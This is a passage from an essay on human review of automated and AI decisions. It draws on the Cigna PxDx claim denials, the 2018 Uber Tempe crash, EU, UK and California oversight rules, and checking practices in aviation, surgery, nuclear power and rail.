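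Elish expects people to blame an operator mainly in the days after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has worked out the causes. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered nothing, and the operators had no way of noticing. But the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

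She writes about how the press and the public assign blame, and leaves legal liability aside. Her cases illustrate the idea but don't show how common it is. Her definition also depends on how much control the person really had, which is debatable in both cases below.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, about a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for refusal and a Cigna doctor signed the refusal. In many states, an insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after a doctor has reviewed it.

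Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000. At five minutes per file, those would have taken about 10,000 hours, enough to occupy thirty doctors full-time for the two months. Former employees said the doctors didn't see the patients' records at all. They signed refusals in batches, and one former doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

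This is about as clear as evidence from logs can be, and Cigna already had it. Every month it sent each doctor a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The people who could see the carelessness in these figures were using them to measure output. The carelessness began to have consequences for Cigna only when outsiders obtained the figures.

The people who controlled the list had far more influence over the refusals than the doctors who signed them. In 2014, for example, Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating that it would then refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the executive who led the creation of PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that having doctors review each refusal would have meant hiring many more.

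Patients bore the cost of any mistakes. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Van Terheyden, a doctor, persisted, but Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

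Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was incorrect that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. The reviews took place after treatment, it said, so they didn't stop anyone from receiving care. In court, Cigna has argued that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to the claims, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

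The patients sued Cigna rather than its doctors. They filed the case in California in July 2023, according to the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In a *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims en masse without meaningful medical review. The judge dismissed some of their legal claims in March 2025 but let others continue because, Courthouse News reports, Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. Cigna's promise of human review therefore gave the patients grounds to sue.

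No court has decided whether Cigna broke the law. By late August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were coordinating witness questioning with a similar case in Connecticut, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). An earlier *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from the same month left two named plaintiffs. Like Elish's operators, the doctors have little control over the system, and their names are on its decisions. So far, though, it is the company that has faced legal consequences.

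### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018 a self-driving test car owned by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her job was closer to that of a programmer who lets an agent work and interrupts it when something looks wrong than to that of a claims handler, who approves actions in advance.

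The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign legal blame. In-car video showed that Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On an earlier pass along the same stretch, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout.

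Vasquez's lawyers later disputed what she was looking at. They said the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. They named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as its probable cause, but they also found that a series of decisions by Uber had left the car depending on her. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact,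 it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled while the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

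Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars. Its supervisors said they rarely watched the footage from inside the cars, but over eleven months their occasional checks identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage before the crash, and she had won a performance award for the previous quarter. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

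Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another Arizona county, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a March letter that gave no reasons. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the prosecutor told the judge she had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee.

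Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, and looking away for 26.5 seconds goes beyond letting one's mind wander. But the NTSB also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Uber had caught 18 other operators using phones, so it had good reason to expect the problem. It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible, but Elish's idea helps explain why prosecutors charged only her.

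When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera system that warns operators who look away for several seconds and sends a report to their supervisor. Uber made these changes nearly two years before prosecutors charged Vasquez, who could not have made any of them herself. The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before it allows them to test on public roads.

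### What the EU's AI Act requires

A law on human review can require a result, such as reviewers stopping 99% of wrong proposals. It can also require that reviewers have the knowledge, time and authority to do the job, that they follow a procedure such as a check by two people, or that there is a record of what happened. A careless reviewer can have the time and authority, follow the procedure and leave a record, but over many cases will not achieve the required result.

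The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, so a bank in the EU would have to follow the rules for a loan decision like Malik's. The rules don't cover a system that settles claims for flooded kitchens. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

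Article 14 mainly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness is also weak protection, since the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could fail and still followed its wrong instructions.

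Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't say so. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 12 requires developers to build systems that can produce them. These logs mostly record what the machine did, so a bank could comply without recording whether Malik had opened the employer's letter.

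The Act has a specific rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the logs must identify them. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9%. But their mistakes will often coincide, because a face that closely resembles the suspect's will mislead both. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, although their mistakes can deprive people of their freedom.

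All these duties fall on organisations. An organisation that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act has no fine for an employee who approves a bad proposal.

### When a click doesn't count as a decision

Careless review also matters under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. A law, a contract or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

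Green complained that an organisation can escape such rules by adding somebody to click "approve". European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance under which token approval doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In the SCHUFA case, a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The company that produced the score can therefore be responsible for a decision that a bank officer formally makes. The court didn't say how strongly a lender has to rely on the score for this to apply.

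The other rulings concerned ride-hailing drivers. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software only flagged suspicious patterns, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Two people had approved each closure, much as the AI Act requires for biometric matches, but this was little evidence that they had made a real decision. In a companion ruling, the court applied Article 22 to several automated decisions by Ola, a rival company.

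Under these rulings, an organisation has to prove that its reviewers made a difference. It would struggle to do so if it had recorded only names and times.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. These provisions came into force in February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rested on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about it. The householder could argue that a twenty-second click fails the test. If a court agreed, the insurer could still use the agent, but it would have to tell the householder about the automated decision, hear their objections and provide a real human review on request.

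### California's more detailed test

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more specifically. Its rules apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about employment or housing. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A hiring manager who understands the software's ranking and is allowed to overrule it, but never opens an applicant's references, would probably not meet the condition on analysis. The employer might then have to give applicants a notice and, in some cases, a way to opt out.

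Separate rules, in force since October 2025, require California employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

A California law in force since January 2025 lets health insurers use software in their reviews, but does not let the software refuse care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances. A doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a file would break this rule, but it would be much harder to prove that a doctor had broken it if they opened each file and glanced at it for ten seconds.

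| Rule | Main demand | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system can log events automatically | Record |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system | Capacity |
| AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Two people separately confirm each match | Procedure |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, supported reviewers; logs kept for six months | Capacity and record |
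| GDPR, Article 22, with guidance | A reviewer who can change the decision and considers the data | Capacity and procedure |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful human involvement, not defined | Procedure |
| California privacy rules | A reviewer who understands, analyses and can change the decision | Capacity and procedure |
| California employment rules | Data kept for four years | Record |
| California health insurance law | A clinician considers the individual patient | Procedure |

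None of these rules requires a measured result, so an insurer could comply with any of them without testing its reviewers on seeded errors. None sets a maximum caseload or expressly requires an employer to record how long reviewers take. ProPublica could report the 1.2-second figure because Cigna had collected the data for its own purposes.

### The case for holding the reviewer liable

Some reviewers have everything they need to do the job and choose not to. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times and had a clear view of the road. Personal liability gives people in her position a reason to pay attention when nobody is watching. If they faced no consequences, their employers could keep them attentive only by watching them constantly.

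Personal responsibility for decisions can also strengthen a reviewer's position against an employer. Doctors who could lose their licences for signing unread refusals would have a good reason to reject a quota of 3,000 a day, and an insurer that needs licensed doctors would have to take their objection seriously. It helps a claims handler much less, because claims handlers have no licence to lose and the insurer can replace them within weeks.

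Fining a company can also leave no individual accountable, because the shareholders pay the fine and the manager who set the target may have moved to another job. Courts avoid this when they penalise lawyers personally for invented citations. But unlike the claims handler, a lawyer usually decides how long to spend on the work.

The main argument against making reviewers liable is that punishment can deter someone from watching television at work, but it can't give a handler with 63 seconds the time to read two pages or keep a tired person's mind from wandering. Liability may also persuade the most careful people to leave, because they understand the risk best. And it makes a rubber-stamping arrangement easier for the employer to keep, since the employer can blame an individual whenever something goes wrong and leave the target unchanged.

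In civil cases, British and American law already shifts much of the cost to employers, who are generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work. Employees themselves still face dismissal, the loss of a licence or prosecution, which are hard to divide according to each party's share of the fault. A court can order a company to pay 70% of the damages, but if a prosecutor charges only the operator, the operator alone bears any conviction.

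### Answering for caseload, time and authority

A common principle in the economics of law is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In Tempe, Uber could have kept the second operator, watched more of the footage or delayed testing until Volvo's brakes worked alongside its own software. At the insurer, a manager can change the target for every handler at once.

Managers have little financial reason to do so as long as the insurer pays only for mistakes people complain about. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims and staff time costs £25 an hour. Spending 63 seconds on each claim instead of five minutes saves 658 hours, or about £16,500. If the faster pace lets through 50 more underpayments of £2,850, householders lose £142,500. But if only 5% of them appeal, as Cigna expected of its patients, the insurer pays back about £7,100 and still saves more than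 £9,000. If it had to find and correct all 50, the faster pace would cost it a net £126,000. Making the handlers personally liable would barely change these figures for the insurer.

An organisation could therefore have to show and answer for three things the reviewer doesn't control: how many cases each reviewer handles, how long the evidence takes to read, and how often supervisors reverse a reviewer's rejections. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, comes close to this for companies such as Uber. They will need enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively, and they may not dismiss or discipline those staff for overriding the systems' decisions.

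Holding organisations liable can backfire too. An employer that fears liability may watch its reviewers more closely, or collect signed forms as proof that everyone followed the procedure. It may also stop measuring review times, having seen what Cigna's scorecards revealed. A legislature could discourage this by requiring courts to treat a decision as if no human had reviewed it, unless the organisation could show that the reviewer had time to examine the evidence and the power to reject the proposal. Deleting the review logs would then weaken the organisation's case.

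The reviewer could still be liable for conduct that working conditions don't explain. A useful test is whether most competent people would have done the same in that position. Nearly everyone with 400 claims a day would skip the second page of the plumber's report, so the insurer is responsible for that failure. A handler with 84 claims who approves them unread while watching a film has much less of an excuse, and so does one who falsifies the record afterwards.

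The law can hold both an organisation and individuals within it responsible. In British banks and insurers, regulators can take action against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows in advance who is responsible for each area. If a senior manager's statement at the insurer covered claims handling, that manager would have to justify the target of 400 claims a day.

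## How aviation, nuclear power, railways and medicine check their operators

Airlines, nuclear power stations, railways and hospitals have long employed people to check things that are nearly always right. All four industries try to keep those people attentive, detect their lapses and limit the resulting harm, but they rely on these three approaches to very different degrees. Their experience gives an insurer some idea of which approaches would help handlers who have 63 seconds for each claim.

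### The pilot who watches

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors. The monitoring pilot reads out checklists, calls out heights and confirms what the flying pilot enters into the computer. These procedures are meant to keep both pilots attentive by giving them something to check or say at set moments.

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examined how well these safeguards worked on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an experienced airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every departure from procedure, however small. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight. The error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%, because crews had many opportunities for error on each flight. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 items.

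The crews corrected only 18% of these deviations. They did best with mistakes in operating the aircraft, such as a wrongly set switch, and corrected 35% of those. They corrected only 6% of lapses in monitoring, which is how the second pilot is supposed to catch the first pilot's mistakes. Pilots skipped a required cross-check 113 times, and the omission was corrected only once.

Captains who were monitoring corrected 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, compared with 12.1% for first officers, who are junior to them. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed less or were less willing to challenge a captain. An airline would need to know which, because teaching first officers what to look for won't help those who notice a deviation but don't mention it.

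In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item before looking at it or without looking at all, or reported a wrong setting as correct. One captain answered "On" when the air supply was off. A pilot may look straight at a switch and see the setting he expects, because he has often set it moments earlier and has found it in the right position on hundreds of flights.

Pilots also came to rely on the automation they were supposed to back up. As the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the monitoring pilot should call "1,000 feet to go" before an automatic chime sounds. Pilots made the call late or not at all about a third of the time. Dismukes and Berman doubt that urging pilots to do better would change much, and suggest airlines might focus on preventing wrong altitude settings instead.

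They also explain how good checking habits can fade without anyone noticing. A pilot who skips a check usually sees nothing happen, because the setting was right anyway, whereas one who handles the controls badly feels the aircraft respond.

Many lapses in aviation do not lead to accidents because several safeguards overlap. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible effect and about 9% put the aircraft into a state that the crew had to correct. On eight of the 60 flights, the aircraft's speed, path or engine power was still outside the limits at the height where the rules required the crew to abandon the approach, but the crew continued to land. All eight aircraft were within limits before touchdown, though one landed too far along the runway.

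Occasionally all these checks fail. Crew error was officially the main cause of 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that in five of these, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist didn't catch the omission. In Madrid in August 2008, a crew tried to take off without setting the wing flaps, and the warning that should have alerted them did not sound.

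Airlines also expose lapses through flight-data monitoring. Recorders store speed, height and control settings, and software later searches every flight for events such as overly fast approaches. International standards require this monitoring for large airliners and require airlines to protect the people whose data they use. In many American programmes, only a designated person, often from the pilots' union, can find out who was flying.

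Such software could have found those eight landings without anyone in the jump seat, but it would not have shown that the monitoring pilot failed to speak up. It measures what happened to the aircraft, so it is more like counting wrong payments than timing how long handlers spend on a claim. Airlines adopted it alongside many other improvements, so it is hard to say how many accidents it has prevented.

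### The checklist in the operating theatre

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from aviation. Before the first incision, someone asks aloud whether the team has the right patient and whether the patient has allergies or needs antibiotics. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item list. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison at 101 hospitals, after the province encouraged checklists and began to publish how often hospitals used them.

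| | Eight hospitals, before | After | Ontario, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the first study, but in Ontario both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The plausible range for the odds of death there ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the checklist may have saved some lives, but it almost certainly did not halve the death rate.

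Both studies may be right. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part, and local teams trained the staff and watched how they used the checklist. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Ontario hospitals also reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a hospital could report this even if staff only ticked the 19 boxes without discussing the patient.

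Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements could have helped the eight hospitals, and other changes could have hidden a benefit in Ontario. Even so, an insurer that sees good results from a forcing step in one enthusiastic office shouldn't assume that ordering every office to use it will produce the same results.

### When two people miss the same error

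A second checker looks like an easy way to reduce errors. If two handlers each miss 20% of wrong payments, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of wrong payments (0.20 × 0.20) get past both.

But suppose that half of each handler's misses have a cause that affects both of them, such as a confusing scan of the plumber's report. They then miss the same 10% of wrong payments together. Each misses another 10% for unrelated reasons, and these misses coincide in about 1% of cases. The pair therefore misses about

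0.10 + 0.10² = 0.11, or 11%

| Number of handlers | All miss it, if misses are unrelated | All miss it, if half have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

When handlers' errors share a cause, adding a third handler makes almost no difference, and no number of handlers can bring the figure below 10%. Nuclear engineers make a similar calculation for backup equipment, because the same faulty repair may cause two identical pumps to fail together.

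A second checker can also make the first one less careful. If each handler relaxes because a colleague will look too, and their individual miss rate rises from 20% to 45%, the pair misses 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of errors even if their misses are unrelated. The insurer then pays for a second handler but catches no more errors than one careful handler would. Needless rejections also increase if either handler can reject a proposal. Two handlers who each reject 10% of correct proposals will together reject up to 19%.

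An AI agent's suggestion is an especially strong shared cause of error. Without it, one handler might miss the word "overnight" because the phone rang, while the other reads the page properly. If both first see the summary "£1,150, slow leak, corroded joint", it draws their attention to the same two words and omits the same contrary fact.

In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, students using a computer that announced events missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. If their misses were unrelated, two students without the computer would both miss about 0.1% of these events, and two students with it would both miss about 17%. Both figures would be higher if the same events were hard for both students. A second reviewer who didn't see the computer's output would not share this cause of error, but a bad scan could still mislead both reviewers.

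Nuclear power stations use independent verification. For example, one worker sets a valve and another later goes to it alone to confirm its position. They go separately because the second might otherwise follow the first to the wrong valve. This check comes after the action, so it can't prevent a mistake that does immediate harm. When a mistake could do such harm, a second worker stands beside the first and confirms each step before it happens, though this makes the check less independent.

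A two-person rule prevents anyone from performing a sensitive action alone, mainly to guard against sabotage or theft. It can work for that purpose even if the second person understands little of the task, but it does not ensure that either person thinks carefully.

Two people may also fail to act independently because they work for the same manager. A second handler who must meet the same target of 400 claims a day has the same reason to hurry as the first. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that when astronauts' lives depend on software, NASA has it checked by a separate team with its own managers and budget.

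In hospitals, the first nurse to check a medicine often influences the second without meaning to. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check about 3,560 of these. Only about 1% of the required checks were independent. In more than nine out of ten, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose they had calculated. The researchers found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors.

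Double reading of mammograms has better evidence behind it. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists examine each woman's images, and a third person or a panel settles disagreements. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled trials of the practice in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*. When disagreements were settled this way, double reading found roughly 8% more cancers than single reading and called back about 6% fewer women for further tests.

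That is a real gain, but smaller than it would be if the two radiologists missed cancers independently. If each missed 20% of cancers and their misses were unrelated, adding the second radiologist would raise the share found from 80% to 96%, a relative increase of 20%. If half their misses had a shared cause, the share would rise to 89%, a relative increase of about 11%. The observed gain is closer to the second figure. This comparison is rough, because the true miss rate may not be 20% and the person who settles disagreements will sometimes dismiss a real cancer.

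A Swedish trial of breast screening suggests that concentrating reviewers' attention on the riskiest cases can save work and catch more cancers. Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI scored each examination. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group with 44% fewer readings, compared with 203 in the standard group. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial can't separate the effect of the AI's scores from that of the marks it placed on the images.

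### The button that drivers press by reflex

Railways have tried especially hard to build machines that confirm the operator is paying attention. On British trains, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a bell in the cab as the train approaches a green signal, and a horn if the signal shows caution or red. The driver must press a button to cancel the horn, or the brakes come on. A yellow and black disc then reminds the driver of the warning.

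The railway's Automatic Warning System (AWS) is designed on the assumption that a driver who cancels a warning has noticed it. *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, by McLeod, Walker and Mills, reports that 155 of 277 drivers (56%) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically", most of them only a few times. The paper also examines a small sample of data from a train's recorder. In seven of the eleven cases, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn sounded, apparently because he had seen the track magnet that triggers it. In the other four, he took an average of 0.6 seconds to respond to the horn.

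These drivers weren't necessarily careless. The same horn sounds for a caution, a red signal and many speed limits, and often the driver doesn't need to slow down. In five of the eleven cases, the train accelerated around the time the driver cancelled the warning, which McLeod and colleagues say is usually appropriate. After cancelling hundreds of warnings that needed no action, a driver will find it easy to cancel one that requires a response.

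At Ladbroke Grove in west London in 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal and hit an express, killing 31 people. The commuter train's driver had cancelled three Automatic Warning System (AWS) warnings before the collision, according to *Right Track 41*, published by Britain's rail safety body, RSSB. Near Didcot in 2007, another driver passed a red signal, but there was no collision. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2008) thought it most likely that he had lost focus and cancelled two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal.

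The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found the same weakness in Queensland. Its *Automatic warning system alert limitations* criticises the use of one alarm for every restrictive signal, because drivers may become used to it. The railway then depends heavily on rules and procedures, which the bureau calls "fundamentally limited". The bureau has closed the issue as "not addressed". A control-room alarm for trains that pass red signals could have exposed lapses, but ATSB (2025) found that it sometimes gave no alert at automatic signals.

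Another kind of device tests whether the driver is awake by requiring them to press a button or pedal at regular intervals. If they don't, the train brakes. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, compared people's use of such a device with measurements of their brain activity and eye movements. They found that drivers developed a rhythm that let them operate it correctly even at low levels of alertness. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983), in *The SIFA train function safety circuit*, suggest that people trained on the device may do this by rousing themselves just enough, and at just the right moment, to press it.

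In New South Wales in 1997, the crew of a freight train passed signals at danger and kept acknowledging their vigilance device until a collision was inevitable. *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) concluded that people can operate such a device without conscious attention.

The railway can't easily fix this by prompting drivers more often, either. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) reports that the British device waits 60 seconds, then gives the driver five more seconds to respond. At 125 miles per hour, a train covers more than two miles in that time. But a confidential report, published as ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, complained that on long journeys a vigilance device can demand attention every 25 seconds, and that drivers have to look away from the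 track to check its light.

These devices are still worth having, because they stop the train if the driver collapses. An insurer could use a similar timer to confirm that a handler was at the desk, but not that the handler was reading the plumber's report.

### Protection that does not wait

After Ladbroke Grove, British railways installed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) at higher-risk signals. As RAIB explains, TPWS applies the brakes if a train passes a protected signal at red or approaches it too fast, whether or not the driver has cancelled a warning.

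The rail regulator, ORR, cites an estimate that TPWS removed about 85% of the risk from trains passing red signals on main lines. It adds that nobody has died or been injured in such an incident on the main line since the 1999 regulations requiring the system came into force. Other improvements took place at the same time. A minister told Parliament that the most serious overruns had fallen by 70% in 18 months, but that not all of the fall was due to TPWS (Hansard, 2003). Even so, the result is far better than anything the vigilance devices achieved.

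People can still defeat an automatic barrier. The same minister assured Parliament that drivers could not switch TPWS off. RAIB's *Report 27/2007* (2007) describes how TPWS stopped a freight train at Purley in 2006, 35 metres beyond a red signal, and the driver immediately reset it and drove on without speaking to the signaller. In 2015 the crew of a steam train cancelled an automatic brake application after the train had slowed by only about 8 miles per hour. Rail Technology Magazine reports that this also affected the protection at later signals, and that the train went on to pass one at red.

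Barriers are also missing where somebody judged them less necessary. In 2022 a tired freight driver passed a red signal near Doncaster at 48 miles per hour and ran into a stationary train. According to RAIB's *Collision between two freight trains at Loversall Carr Junction, Doncaster* (2023), the signal had been in view for about nine seconds and had AWS but no TPWS. The driver was on his fifth shift in a row and had an undiagnosed sleep condition. Europe's more complete train control system would reduce such gaps, but RSSB says it could take decades to install across Britain.

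Nuclear power depends even less on a person's attention in the first moments of an emergency. When enough instruments detect a dangerous condition, the protection system shuts the reactor down within seconds. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic protection against any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. It also expects designers to let operators start a safety system but not cancel one that is working correctly.

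The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why that last requirement matters. The reactor shut down and emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted.

But automatic protection can fail too, and then people may be the only safeguard left. In February 1983, the automatic system at the Salem power station in New Jersey sent a shutdown signal, but both circuit breakers that should have acted on it stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the shutdown button at almost the same moment. The same maintenance problem affected both breakers, so having two gave little extra protection.

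The insurer could use the same rule about who may override what. If software finds that the reason for a reduced payment conflicts with the plumber's report, it could hold the payment and prevent the handler from releasing it alone. The handler could still stop any payment the software had allowed. The insurer would also have to test the software regularly with known conflicts, since long periods without an alarm might mean it had stopped working.

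### How far the comparison holds

One could object that a claims handler has little in common with a pilot. Pilots and train drivers train for months or years and must pass regular tests. Engineers know most of the ways in which an aircraft or a signal can fail. A pilot who uses the controls badly finds out at once, and a crew makes only a few critical decisions on each flight. People who review AI often have no special training, face errors nobody has listed, rarely learn how a case turned out and make hundreds of decisions. A claims handler, for example, may have to judge 400 claims a day.

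The contrast applies to flying an aircraft or driving a train, but much less to checking. Pilots get little feedback on their monitoring, and a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for years. Operators may make few individual decisions, but they carry out many checks, and a pilot working through 197 checklist items or a driver repeatedly cancelling a warning horn is doing a task quite similar to the handler's.

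The failures in these industries are therefore better evidence about AI review than the successes. Well-trained pilots and drivers, who would be in any crash themselves, still answered checks without looking. There is no reason to expect a handler to be more careful when the loss falls on a householder they will never meet.

The successes are harder to copy, because the best barriers protect against dangers that a machine can recognise. TPWS acts only on whether the signal is red and how fast the train is going. No sensor can detect that an insurer has misunderstood a clause about slow leaks. The railway's approach would work much better for stopping an AI agent from deleting a database than for stopping one from misreading a policy.

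An airline can spread a second pilot's wages over 150 passengers, but a second handler might cost more than some claims are worth. An AI agent may also change several times a year. Airlines retrain pilots who move to a different type of aircraft, while a handler may not know that the insurer has replaced the model.

Claims review also has some advantages. There is usually time to correct a mistaken payment, and the documents stay on the screen. The insurer can easily plant errors in claims, as airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags, whereas an airline can safely test pilots in an emergency only in a simulator.

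### Learning from mistakes people admit

Aviation also depends on people to report lapses that nobody else saw. In the United States, pilots can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system so that the regulator doesn't receive reports directly, and removes the names. If the regulator learns of a violation some other way, it will generally not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it within ten days. This protection covers inadvertent violations, but not accidents, crimes or pilots with a violation in the previous five years.

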